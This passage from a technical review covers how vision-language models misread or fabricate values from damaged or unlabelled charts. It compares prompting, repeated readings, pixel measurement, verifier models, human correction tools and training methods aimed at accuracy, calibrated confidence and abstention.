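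The share of the image that a mask covers is also a poor guide to the harm it does, since masks over labels and legends did more damage than others of similar size. A 10% threshold would have let all of those masks through, because none covered more than 7% of the image. Checking whether a mask overlaps an axis number, a legend entry or the bar in question would be better.

Restoration is risky for a different reason. If a logo hides everything above 30 on the axis, a restoration program has to generate the rest of the bar without knowing its height. The vision-language model could then read the restored bar accurately, and nobody could tell from its answer that the value was fabricated.

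### Changing what the prompt asks for

Many chart tests use prompts that don't let a model express uncertainty. *EncQA* (2025), a benchmark of how well models read the visual features of charts, puts "Answer using only a single number" before each numerical question. This makes answers easy to grade, but a model that follows the instruction cannot give a range or abstain.

A prompt can instead ask for an estimate with a range and accept "the image does not support an estimate" as an answer. No published study appears to have measured how such a prompt affects chart readings.

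The nearest evidence comes from the documents in MM-AQA, some of which contain charts. Madhusudhan and colleagues compared a standard prompt with one that stated consequences for wrong answers:

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable items, standard prompt | With consequences | Correct on answerable items, standard prompt | With consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 64.6% |
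| GPT-5 | 2.0% | 53.5% | 62.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 3.6% | 37.9% | 58.2% | 59.8% |

For GPT-5, the stronger prompt prevented about half of the unsupported answers and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. That is a good result for a change of wording, although GPT-5 still answered 46% of the questions that it should have declined.

Instructions to refuse can work much worse with other models and prompts. *Dr. No* (2026) tested one on UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images. Correct refusals rose substantially, but accuracy on the answerable questions collapsed.

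Models also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The correction Epstein and colleagues used for text questions could widen them if it were based on charts with similar damage.

The matched charts described earlier would make it easy to test prompts directly. Each model would receive the intact, inferable and unrecoverable copies with three prompts: one that demands a number, one that also permits abstention, and one that asks for a range or an abstention. A useful prompt would reduce fabricated values on the unrecoverable copies without causing abstentions on the other two. Adding blurred copies would show whether the ranges widen as the image gets worse.

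### Reading the same chart several times

A model often gives different answers when it rereads the same chart. Berkane and colleagues had TinyChart, a small model specialised for charts, extract a table from each of 1,000 charts twenty times. For 99.4% of the charts, at least one table differed from the others, and for 49%, the tables differed in their numbers of rows or columns.

In May 2026 they proposed using this variation to get better values, a method they call self-ensembling. It works as follows:

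1. A program sends the same chart and prompt to the model twice and receives two tables.
2. It converts the entries in each table to numbers and treats anything that is not a number as missing.
3. It matches the rows and columns across tables by the spelling of their labels, and drops any that appear in fewer than 20% of the tables.
4. For each cell, it takes the median of the numbers it has.
5. It requests another table and updates the medians. It stops when at least 95% of the cells have changed by no more than 1% in two consecutive updates, or after 20 tables.

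Suppose five tables give 40, 42, 41, 55 and 42 for the same bar. The median is 42, but the mean is 44 because the stray 55 raises it. Llama 4 Scout scored 30.4 out of 100 with a single reading, 30.5 with means and 33.1 with medians.

The readings also provide a measure of disagreement. Their distances from the median of 42 are 2, 0, 1, 13 and 0. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 1. Dividing it by 42 gives a relative spread of 2.4%.

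### Gains and costs

The team tested the method on ChartQA and on WB-ChartExtract, their set of 1,000 synthetic charts without data labels. Each chart in WB-ChartExtract uses World Bank data to show one indicator, such as economic growth, for two or three countries. The set has equal numbers of line, area, grouped bar and stacked bar charts, made with four charting programs.

These are the scores on WB-ChartExtract, using the whole-table measure Relative Mapping Similarity, with the cost of processing all 1,000 charts:

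| Model | Score, one reading | Score, repeated readings | Cost, one reading | Cost, repeated readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1.6 Flash | 35.1 | 43.2 | $1.06 | $14.63 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 52.9 | 56.2 | $0.63 | $9.03 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30.4 | 33.1 | $0.28 | $4.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | not tested | $11.09 | not tested |

Two specialised models, DePlot and TinyChart, gained 1.5 and 0.8 points. On ChartQA, gains ranged from 0.1 points for TinyChart to 5.4 for Seed. Across both benchmarks, repeated reading cost about 4 to 16 times as much as a single reading.

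Repeated readings improved every model's score, but a single reading by a better model scored far higher. Repeated readings with Seed cost more than one reading with Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored less than half as high. The method makes most sense for someone who already uses the best model they can afford or has to run a particular model on their own computers.

The gains come only partly from fewer wrong values. For Qwen and Seed, the share of the score lost to wrong values fell by 1.6 to 3.1 points, and the models also left out fewer data points. Llama gained mainly by recovering missing data points, while its losses from wrong values and invented data points rose slightly. A more complete table can therefore score higher even if it contains more numbers that the chart does not support.

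Stopping early saved little on the difficult charts. When Llama read the WB-ChartExtract charts, only 28% met the stopping rule within 20 tables, so the average was still 16 tables per chart. On ChartQA, 80% met the rule, and the average was about 9.

### What agreement can and cannot show

On WB-ChartExtract, tables with more spread tended to be less accurate. The rank correlation between spread and score was −0.34 using each table's median spread, −0.37 using the mean and −0.30 using the largest value. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that ordering the tables from least to most spread also orders them from best to worst score. A correlation near −0.35 is useful for deciding which charts to check first, but many inaccurate tables will have little spread.

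The correlations also apply to whole tables. Berkane and colleagues calculate a spread for each cell but do not report how well it identifies the wrong values within a table. Dividing the spread by the median can also make small values look less reliable than large ones in the same table. If readings typically differ by one unit, the relative spread is 25% for a bar at 4 and 0.25% for a bar at 400, even though the model located both equally well. Dividing by the range of the axis would give both bars the same relative spread.

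Repeated reading cannot remove an error that the model makes every time. If a bar is at 47 and the model reads it as 57 in all five tables, the median is 57 and the spread is zero, so the result looks as certain as five correct readings would. Berkane and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that the spread is not the probability that the value is right.

Using several models instead of one may help, but models can share errors. Half of the sixteen models in PlotGround read a bar at 4.99 as 4, the nearest tick, so a vote among them would also have returned 4.

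The sampling temperature, which controls how random each answer is, also affects agreement. For Llama on WB-ChartExtract, the best results came at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token. Repeated readings then presumably differ only because of small variations in how the service runs the model, so a consistent mistake is even less likely to show up as disagreement between them. A threshold chosen at one temperature may be useless at another.

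The method can also fail on ambiguous charts. In the chart with two similar blues, the March value is either 47 or 62. If the model reads 47 three times and 62 twice, the median is 47 and the median absolute deviation is zero, although two of the five readings disagree. With three readings of each, the median is 54.5, which matches neither bar.

How the program handles missing entries matters most for fabricated values. Suppose four of five tables list a bar as "unreadable" and the fifth lists it as 47. The program discards the four abstentions and reports 47 with a spread of zero. Berkane and colleagues designed the method for charts with readable values, where this rule does little harm. Anyone who uses it on damaged charts should keep every response and count the abstentions, because four out of five is a good reason to leave the cell blank.

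Other systems already use agreement between repeated attempts as a measure of confidence. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes AI agents that extract results from medical papers several times. A value is labelled "high" confidence only if every attempt gives exactly the same number, the source clearly concerns the right group of patients, and the agent did not have to calculate or infer anything. If the figure is low quality, the label can be at most "medium", even if all attempts agree. These extra conditions are sensible because they do not depend on the attempts giving different numbers.

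Madhusudhan and colleagues tested having a model abstain when its repeated answers disagree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each question ten times, and the system abstained if no answer had a majority. On the exam questions, it abstained on only 17% of the unanswerable items, and the rule lowered accuracy on the answerable ones from about 61% to 49%. This was worse than abstaining at random. On the document questions, the rule did slightly better than chance. Evidently, the model often repeated the same guess when evidence was missing, and its correct answers often lacked a majority.

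### Measuring pixels

A model that can run code can also measure a chart instead of estimating values visually. It can crop the relevant panel, enlarge it, find the pixel positions of the bar and two axis numbers, and calculate the bar's value.

Zhang and colleagues tried this in PlotGround with Claude Code, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5. The agent answered 500 questions under three conditions, in which it had the paper's text plus the figures, the authors' source tables, or both.

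| Available evidence | Correct within ±5% | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 90.0% | $0.41 | 139 seconds |
| Source tables | 97.4% | $0.11 | 51 seconds |
| Both | 98.2% | $0.12 | 51 seconds |

With only the figures, the agent took about 26 turns per question. It repeatedly cropped and enlarged the panel, and in most runs it measured pixel positions directly. Its successful readings had a median error of 0.39%.

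The 90.0% is not comparable with the 74.4% that Claude Sonnet 5 scored when it answered PlotGround questions directly, because the two experiments differ in too many ways. The agent had the full text of the paper and a different limit on image resolution. Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the questions to remove references to figures and panels, and dropped questions whose answers appeared in the text. Some of these changes make the task easier and others harder. To isolate the benefit of measuring, the researchers would need to give the same model the same questions and images with and without the tools.

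The experiment gives clearer evidence for the simpler remedy of looking for the data before reading the chart. Source tables made the agent more accurate at about a quarter of the cost. When it had both tables and figures, it opened the tables for 492 of the 500 questions and looked at a figure for only 20.

Source tables are not always right. While checking their questions, Zhang and colleagues found eight figures that disagreed with the data the figures' authors had posted. In one, the data implied a value of 8.28, but the bar ended at about 7.7. GPT-5.6 Sol's readings matched the figure in all eight cases. Comparing a model's chart readings with the source table can therefore reveal mistakes in a paper, although some differences will be the model's own errors.

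Measurement also leaves a record that someone can check. An agent could be required to report the two axis numbers it used, their pixel positions and the position of the bar, so that a program could recalculate the value. If the axis had no numbers, the agent couldn't complete the record honestly. PlotGround doesn't show whether an agent would then stop or invent the missing numbers, because all its questions are about values that can be read from the chart.

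### Having a second model check the answer

A check that takes less compute is to show the image and the proposed answer to another model. Madhusudhan and colleagues used one model call to answer each question and another to verify the answer. The verifier could approve the answer or replace it with an abstention.

On the document questions, with a standard prompt, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's abstentions on unanswerable items from 17% to 85%, but lowered its correct answers on answerable items from 67% to 46%. The tradeoff was better for GPT-5, whose abstentions rose from 2% to 69% while its correct answers fell from 63% to 56%. Allowing up to three rounds of revision did not improve the overall balance for either model.

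With the prompt that stated consequences, Claude had a 71% abstention rate and still answered 65% of the answerable items correctly. Changing the prompt is therefore the better first step. A verifier makes sense where a wrong number would do much more damage than a blank, such as in a medical dataset.

### Drawing the answers back onto the chart

A table of numbers does little to help a person find errors. He and colleagues interviewed five people who regularly extract data from charts. The interviewees could easily see if a row was missing, but they could not verify the values without measuring the chart themselves.

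The team built a tool that makes this check visual. The user first marks two known positions on the axis. The tool then turns each value the model extracted back into a position and draws a marker there. If the marker misses the top of the bar, the user drags it into place and the tool updates the number.

On the 400-pixel example chart, a reading of 57 for the bar at 47 would put the marker 40 pixels too high, which is hard to miss. If the model smoothed out a spike on a line chart, the user would see markers off the line there. The first step would be difficult on an axis without numbers, because the user would have no values to enter.

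The tool helps less with false precision. A reading of 47.3 puts the marker only about one pixel above the top of the bar, and on the blurred copy, a marker at any value from 45 to 49 would look equally good. A program could round each value to the precision that the pixels allow, and a user could mark the highest and lowest plausible positions to record a range, but the tool that He and colleagues built does neither.

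They tested it with 12 people, each of whom checked 24 real charts. The values came from a model the team had trained for this task. Charts with six data points took 31 seconds on average, and charts with fifteen took 33. The times were similar because most of the work was marking the axis, which participants named as the main burden. Several suggested ways to speed this up, such as finding the axis positions automatically or reusing them for similar charts.

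Participants rated the tool 94.8 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. On average, they rated their satisfaction with the corrected data 4.9 out of 5, but the accuracy of the model's original values only 3.7. They evidently did not overtrust the model, at least while they could see its errors.

He and colleagues conclude that the tool is faster than an older one, ChartSense. For bar charts, their participants checked fifteen points in about 32 seconds, while the published time for ChartSense is about 35 seconds for nine points. For line charts, the times are 36 seconds for the tool and 58 for ChartSense. But different people used the two tools on different charts, so this is only a rough comparison. The study did not include a group using WebPlotDigitizer, the tool many researchers use now.

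The study also cannot show how many errors people would miss on their own, because an experimenter checked every chart and participants could continue only when all the values were accurate to the pixel. In ordinary use, a person who sees a marker near the top of a bar may accept it without looking closely. A follow-up could plant small errors and count how many of them people correct.

### Choosing which values a person should check

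Half a minute per chart is manageable for a hundred charts but not for a hundred thousand, so a large project needs a way to pick out the doubtful values. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for forms, invoices and similar business documents.

Their system leaves the original extraction model, Gemini 3 Flash, unchanged. A smaller open model receives the document and the extracted values, and draws a box around where each value appears. A small neural network then estimates the probability that each value is right and the probability that its box is right. A reviewer who gets a doubtful value also sees where it supposedly came from.

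The two probabilities are separate because either the value or the box can be wrong while the other is correct. For charts, the equivalent would be giving the right number but marking the wrong bar, or marking the right bar but misreading its value.

The extraction model needs no training, but the rest of the system does. The team trained the probability network on about 75,000 fields from 8,840 documents, and got the best results after also training the smaller model to find the boxes. On new documents of the same kinds, 60% of all extracted values were correct. The system gave 45% of the values at least 90% confidence, and 94.5% of those were correct, so reviewers could concentrate on the other 55% of values.

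The confidence scores worked less well on unfamiliar documents. On one set of forms, 82% of the values above the same threshold were correct, compared with 77% of all values. Harikrishnan and colleagues therefore advise against reusing a threshold on a new kind of document. Labelling about 120 fields from the new set raised the AUROC of the confidence in the boxes from 0.64 to 0.91 on one set and from 0.68 to 0.83 on the other. A team that moves from clean charts to scans will probably need to label some scans.

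Adapting this design to unlabelled charts would require replacing one of its most useful signals as well as the training set. That signal comes from reading the text inside the box and comparing it with the extracted value, but an unlabelled bar has no text to read. The system would instead have to locate the top of the bar and two axis numbers, calculate the value from their positions, and compare that with the model's answer.

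There is also no evidence yet that this approach catches fabricated values. Harikrishnan and colleagues found too few in their documents to study. A chart version would need many examples with missing axis numbers or covered bars, where any number the model gives should receive low confidence.

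## Training models to read better and admit uncertainty

Developers who can retrain a model want it to make fewer wrong readings and to have confidence that matches how often its readings are right. Improving accuracy does not necessarily improve that match. For example, if training raises a model's accuracy on blurred charts from 60% to 75% and its average confidence from 70% to 95%, the model makes fewer mistakes, but its overconfidence doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points.

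### From single points to whole tables

Using a method called ExChart, He and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to read unlabelled charts. The method has two stages because people tend to make sense of the axes before they read values.

In the first stage, each training image has a single mark in an otherwise empty coordinate system, and the model must give the mark's coordinates. On polar axes, it gives the distance from the centre, the angle, and the percentage that a pie slice with that angle would represent. A program drew 40,000 images for each of the two coordinate systems. In the second stage, the model writes out the full table for each of 50,000 synthetic charts.

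These are the average errors on ExChart-Bench, as a percentage of the largest value in the chart:

| Training | All | Bar | Line | Scatter | Pie | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.01 | 13.72 | 22.40 | 8.18 | 14.64 | 25.47 |
| First stage only | 11.17 | 21.90 | 11.98 | 0.58 | 9.00 | 6.95 |
| Second stage only | 5.94 | 10.82 | 6.69 | 0.62 | 4.50 | 4.59 |
| Both stages | 4.87 | 5.66 | 7.93 | 0.85 | 5.73 | 3.21 |

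With both stages, the small model had a lower overall error than any of the general-purpose models tested, though Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.5V were better on bars and lines. Most of the gain came from the second stage. Adding the first stage improved results on bar and radar charts but made them slightly worse on the other three types. The benchmark has so many bars that their improvement accounts for the whole drop from 5.94% to 4.87%.

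Part of the drop from 16.01% comes from better formatting, since a bad table counts as a 100% error. The untrained model produced unreadable or wrongly shaped tables for about 10% of the charts, and the fully trained model for under 1%. Bad tables therefore probably account for more than half of the original 16%. On tables the program could read, the error may have fallen from 6–8% to about 4%, still a clear improvement.

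The test also favours ExChart somewhat, because the same program drew the training charts and most of the test charts. The error on real charts alone could be higher.

ExChart does not reward the model for declining to answer or expressing uncertainty. The training images include noisy, rotated and low-resolution charts, but the target is always the value in the data behind the chart. The model is therefore trained to give exact values even for poor images, with no examples of declining to answer. He et al. leave confidence scores to future work.

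### Rewarding correct answers

ExChart trains a model to imitate correct tables. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a program scores them, which makes the high-scoring ones more likely in future. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chart-RL*, applied this to chart questions with Qwen2.5-VL 3B. (This team, from Oracle, is not the one that built PlotGround.)

For each question, the model writes eight responses. A response earns 1 point if its answer is within a set relative error of the true value, and another point if it follows the required format. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the others in the group:

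$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose a model reads a badly blurred bar eight times in the right format, and two readings happen to be correct. The correct readings get an $A_i$ of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If the model abstained instead of giving a wrong reading, it would also get −0.6, so a wrong guess is penalized no more than an abstention. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) makes the same point about right-or-wrong rewards for language models in general.

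The method did improve accuracy. The table compares it with two kinds of imitation training, one on answers alone and one on reasoning written by GPT-4o:

| Training | MultiChartQA | ChartInsights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 36.4% |
| Imitating answers | 32.9% | 34.7% |
| Imitating GPT-4o's reasoning | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Chart-RL, 448 hard questions | 41.1% | 40.6% |
| Chart-RL, 6,200 easy questions | 34.8% | 36.0% |

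The easy questions asked for a single value, and the hard ones required several steps. Training on the easy questions did not help on these two tests, but both tests involve a lot of reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about how precisely the model reads a bar.

The Oracle team also tested 25 categories of charts, most of them redrawn versions with changes such as a moved legend, rotated tick labels or a different chart type. Chart-RL was more accurate than answer imitation in 18 categories and equal in 5. It was less accurate on logarithmic axes (30% against 33%) and rescaled data (32% against 34%), the changes that most affect how a position converts to a value.

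Accuracy averaged 36% across the 25 categories with Chart-RL and 34% with answer imitation. This comparison is weak because answer imitation had made the model worse on the other two benchmarks, and the published results for the 25 categories don't include the untrained model. The redrawn charts are also sharp, so the results don't show whether the training helps with blur or noise.

### Captions limited to what the chart shows

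Training captions can also lead a model to invent details. Captions in scientific papers often mention things that are not in the figure, such as the settings of a simulation, so a model trained to reproduce them from the image alone is learning to state things the image doesn't show.

In *ChartCap*, Lim, Ahn and Kim built a set of 565,000 real charts with captions that leave such details out. GPT-4o identified the chart type, title and overall trends, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the exact values, and a smaller model turned the results into sentences. When a chart lacked an item, such as a title, the caption said it was "not specified". To check the test set, people compared each original chart with one redrawn from its caption, which was about 24 times faster than comparing the chart with the caption itself.

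The team trained Phi-3.5-Vision, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on 509,000 of these captions. Crowd workers compared its captions for 100 charts with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the original Phi model. They judged that the trained model's captions had fewer hallucinations in 56% to 57% of the comparisons, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no difference. The workers did not count individual errors.

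Of these three accuracy methods, only ChartCap teaches a kind of abstention, "Not specified". But it applies to parts that a chart never had, and the captions still give exact values, read by Claude, for unlabelled points. In a manual check of 100 samples, the extracted information was right 94% of the time, and some of the mistakes were on logarithmic axes. The trained model may therefore learn to leave out a missing title but still state values too exactly.

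### Adding confidence to the reward

A reward can also depend on the confidence that the model states. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method of this kind for text models, called RLCR. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. With 90% confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being right.

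That expected reward is $p^2$, which is never negative, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right still scores slightly better on average than an abstention that scores zero, as long as the model states 5% confidence. RLCR penalizes false confidence in an invented number without discouraging the model from inventing one.

Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces during training (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). If a model almost always writes 90%, as one small Qwen model did on damaged food photographs, training has few low values to reinforce.

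### Separating seeing from reasoning

*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, April 2026) adapts this approach to images. A wrong answer can come from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning about a correct reading, and a single confidence score does not distinguish between them. For example, a model that calculates the growth between two blurred bars may have high confidence in its arithmetic but low confidence in the heights it read.

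Their model describes what it sees, reasons about it, answers, and then gives two scores from 0 to 10, which are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $v$ is the visual confidence and $q$ the reasoning confidence, the overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

$$c=\frac{2vq}{v+q}$$

Combining a visual confidence of 0.2 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 with a harmonic mean gives an overall confidence of 0.33, while an ordinary average would give 0.55. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score, so high confidence in the reasoning cannot make up for low confidence in what the model saw in the chart.

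The overall confidence is easy to train, because a program can check whether the answer is right. Nobody had labelled whether the model's image descriptions were right, so the team calculated a substitute from two signals:

- **Dependence on the image.** A program masks 80% of the image and measures how much the model's probabilities for the words of its description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image.
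- **Certainty about the words.** The program measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A narrow spread suggests that it is certain.

The visual target $s$, a number between 0 and 1, is high when the description depends strongly on the image and the spread is narrow. The full reward is

$$R=z-2(c-z)^2-0.4(v-s)^2$$

The reasoning confidence has no target of its own and is trained only through $c$. When a response scores below the group's average, the method also penalizes words in the description up to 10% more if they had little visual support.

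The heavier weight on confidence reduces the incentive to guess. If the visual term is ignored, a guess with a 25% chance of being right and an honest confidence of 25% has an expected reward of −0.125. An abstention that the program marks as wrong would score 0 if its confidence were zero. Abstaining in this way therefore has a higher expected reward than guessing whenever the chance of being right is below 50%, although the method was not designed to encourage abstention and the paper reports no abstention rates.

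The method standardises the visual target within each training batch, which ranks images against each other. Even in a batch of unreadable charts, some would therefore get a target above 0.5. The target is also only a moderately good guide to whether a description is right, with an AUROC of 0.746 on 1,500 descriptions judged by a Gemini model.

### What the separate scores achieved

Xiao, Xu and Gan trained on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and compared their method with ten others, including plain requests for a percentage, right-or-wrong rewards and RLCR, which was the strongest. These are averages over thirteen test sets:

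| Model | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | None | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| | Best other method | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | None | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| | Best other method | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

(The paper's text gives the untrained 8B model's calibration error as 0.204, but the thirteen individual scores average 0.401.)

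Training the 4B model to give two scores, but without a visual target, produced a calibration error of 0.164, about the same as RLCR's 0.167. Adding the visual target lowered the error to 0.121, and shifting the blame towards poorly supported words lowered it to 0.098.

On individual test sets, training can improve a model's accuracy while worsening its calibration. On A-OKVQA, which asks everyday questions about photographs, the best competing method raised the 4B model's accuracy from 83.6% to 86.1%, but its calibration error rose from 0.022 to 0.112. VL-Calibration reached 87.5% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.017.

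At least one of the test sets includes charts, mixed with diagrams, tables, documents and other images. Its 1,800 held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems. The 4B model's calibration error on this set fell from 0.622 to 0.026, but the paper gives no separate score for charts. The gain may also depend on how similar the test problems were to the training problems. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set from other sources, the 4B model's error was still 0.335 after training, compared with 0.340 for the best other method.

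To test unanswerable problems, the team removed the images from DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, and kept the text:

| Qwen3-VL 4B | Confidence without the image | Confidence with the image |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.8% | 92.6% |
| RLCR | 53.2% | 93.7% |
| VL-Calibration | 21.8% | 83.4% |

This is a large improvement, but a missing image is much easier to notice than an axis without numbers. The test also measured confidence rather than abstention, so the model may have answered every problem. With the images present, its confidence was still about 8 points above its accuracy of 75.3%. The team examined confident wrong answers by hand and found that the most common cause was that the model saw something that was not in the image.

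### Lowering confidence as the image gets worse

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, train directly on damaged images. Their model answers the same question about a clean image and a corrupted copy, and states its confidence each time. If $c_0$ is the confidence on the clean image and $c_s$ the confidence on a copy with damage of severity $s$, the penalty is

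$$\max(0,\;c_s-c_0+m+\alpha s)$$

where $m$ and $\alpha$ are positive settings. To avoid a penalty, confidence must fall by at least $m+\alpha s$, so worse damage requires a larger drop. A second penalty applies when a wrong answer to a question gets nearly as much confidence as a right answer to the same question, or more.

On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the first penalty lowered calibration error on damaged images and left accuracy largely unchanged. The second mainly improved accuracy. Of all the training methods here, this method comes closest to what is needed for reading blurred charts.

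Its main problem for charts is that it requires confidence to drop even when the damage does no harm. Strong JPEG compression lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score on CHART NOISe by only one point, so the model's confidence should have barely changed. A version for charts could instead base the required drop on how much the damage widens the range of values that fit the image. A developer who draws the training charts can often calculate that range.

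### Training a model to refuse

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (October 2026) compared three ways to make models refuse unanswerable questions about images: instructions, further training, and changes to the model's internal states. They used 900 questions about 176 images. The questions lacked context, assumed something false, were too vague, or asked for a subjective judgment. Another model judged whether each response answered or refused, what reason it gave, and whether it mixed a refusal with an attempted answer.

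Instructing models to refuse when the image lacks evidence raised refusal rates by 19 to 45 percentage points. Moving the instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusal rates by about 8 points for two InternVL3 models but raised them by 15 points for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

Further training had larger effects. The team compared four methods, each using 10,000 examples. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good responses, while DPO, ORPO and SimPO train it to prefer one response over another. Each cell gives the refusal rate without the instruction, then the rate when the instruction comes before the question. The number in brackets is the higher of the two mixed-response rates.

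| Training | InternVL3 2B | InternVL3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 / 41 (2) | 27 / 65 (2) | 35 / 65 (5) |
| Supervised | 88 / 100 (31) | 90 / 98 (23) | 95 / 100 (18) |
| DPO | 40 / 75 (6) | 31 / 70 (2) | 89 / 93 (24) |
| ORPO | 84 / 99 (33) | 87 / 97 (13) | 94 / 100 (22) |
| SimPO | 20 / 48 (3) | 28 / 68 (3) | 39 / 70 (8) |

Models trained with supervised fine-tuning or ORPO refused almost every time, but up to a third of their responses also included an attempted answer. If the question were about a chart, a user could still copy the number from such a response.

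For the third approach, Suresh and colleagues averaged a model's internal states over questions it had refused, subtracted the average over questions it had answered, and added the difference to the model's internal states while it wrote new responses. This raised refusal rates by 1 to 15 points, depending on the model and the prompt. A random change of the same size did not have this effect.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) provides similar evidence from videos of physical events where one change makes the outcome impossible to determine. A simple classifier could often tell from a model's internal states whether the question was answerable, with an AUROC of up to 0.91, but the models rarely abstained. If the same is true of charts, training may only need to teach models to report missing information that their internal states already reflect. Nobody has shown this for a missing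 axis scale.

### Refusing too much and too little

A model that refuses nearly all unanswerable questions is useful only if it still answers the others, and Suresh and colleagues checked this only lightly. They asked each trained model to describe each of the 176 images, and none refused. Accuracy on MMMU, a set of academic questions with images, changed by between −2.2 and +0.9 points, which could be chance. Intervening on internal states also caused no refusals of simple description requests and changed MMMU accuracy by less than half a point.

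These results show that the model does not refuse everything. But describing an image is very different from answering a specific question about a detail that is hard to see but still readable. About a third of the unanswerable questions also asked for subjective judgments, and a model can learn to recognise those questions from their wording alone. The matched charts described earlier would be a stricter test.

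Some benchmarks already score such pairs. The "dual accuracy" metric in MM-UPD, which *Dr. No* uses, gives credit only if the model answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one. Pramono and colleagues also require both, and the best of the 16 models they tested scored only 0.292.

When models refused more often in the MM-AQA tests described earlier, they lost anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 points of accuracy on answerable document questions.

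How much cost is acceptable depends on how many charts are unreadable. Suppose a model reads 90% of readable charts correctly and abstains on 30% of unreadable ones. Training raises the second figure to 95%, but the model also becomes more cautious on readable charts and gets only 70% of them right. These are the results for 1,000 charts:

| Unreadable charts | Fabricated values, before → after | Correct readings, before → after |
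|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 → 2.5 | 855 → 665 |
| 500 | 350 → 25 | 450 → 350 |

If 50 charts are unreadable, the model loses almost six correct readings for every fabricated value the training prevents. If 500 are unreadable, the training prevents more than three fabricated values for every correct reading lost. Training on a set in which half the charts are unreadable may therefore make a model too cautious for ordinary reports.

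A trained confidence score is more flexible, because each user can choose the threshold below which to leave a value blank. For VL-Calibration, a threshold between the averages of 22% and 83% would probably reject many of the problems without images, but the averages don't show how many answerable problems it would also reject.

### When an answer can be nearly right

Most of this evidence comes from questions whose answers are either right or wrong. The general lessons should also apply to charts: rewarding only accuracy encourages guessing, and confidence improves when training targets it. The gains will probably differ in size, because a chart reading can be wrong by any amount.

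A reward with a cut-off ignores most of the information about how large an error is. With a 5% tolerance and a true value of 47, readings of 47 and 49 both count as correct, and readings of 50 and 500 both count as wrong. If the reward also depends on the model's confidence, that confidence will at best be calibrated for the tolerance used in training.

Visual confidence is also harder to define for a chart than for a photograph, where a model either recognises a dog or doesn't. On a blurred chart, a model may locate the top of a bar to within 8 pixels, which is precise enough for some questions but not others. A range would express this uncertainty better than a single visual score.

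Another approach changes the training target. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) describes how to train a language model on ranges and limits using the digits it already writes. The training raises the total probability of all numbers that fit an observation, rather than the probability of one exact number. Those numbers would be every value from 45 to 49 for the earlier blurred bar, and every value of at least 30 for a bar whose top is hidden by a logo.

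Such training would not push a model towards decimals that nobody can read from the image. But it would reward putting all the probability on 47 as much as spreading it over the range, because 47 falls within it. Training on exact values does push a model towards such decimals, but it also rewards spreading probability over the whole range when many blurred bars look alike and have different true values. ExChart's training on degraded images might therefore have improved its token probabilities, even though the model writes only one number. He and colleagues did not measure these probabilities.

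A developer could also reward the model directly for a good range, using the interval score divided by the axis length, so that the penalty would be smaller for a near miss than for a large one. The training set would still need charts without axis numbers, where the model is rewarded only for abstaining, and enough readable charts that always refusing would earn a low reward overall.
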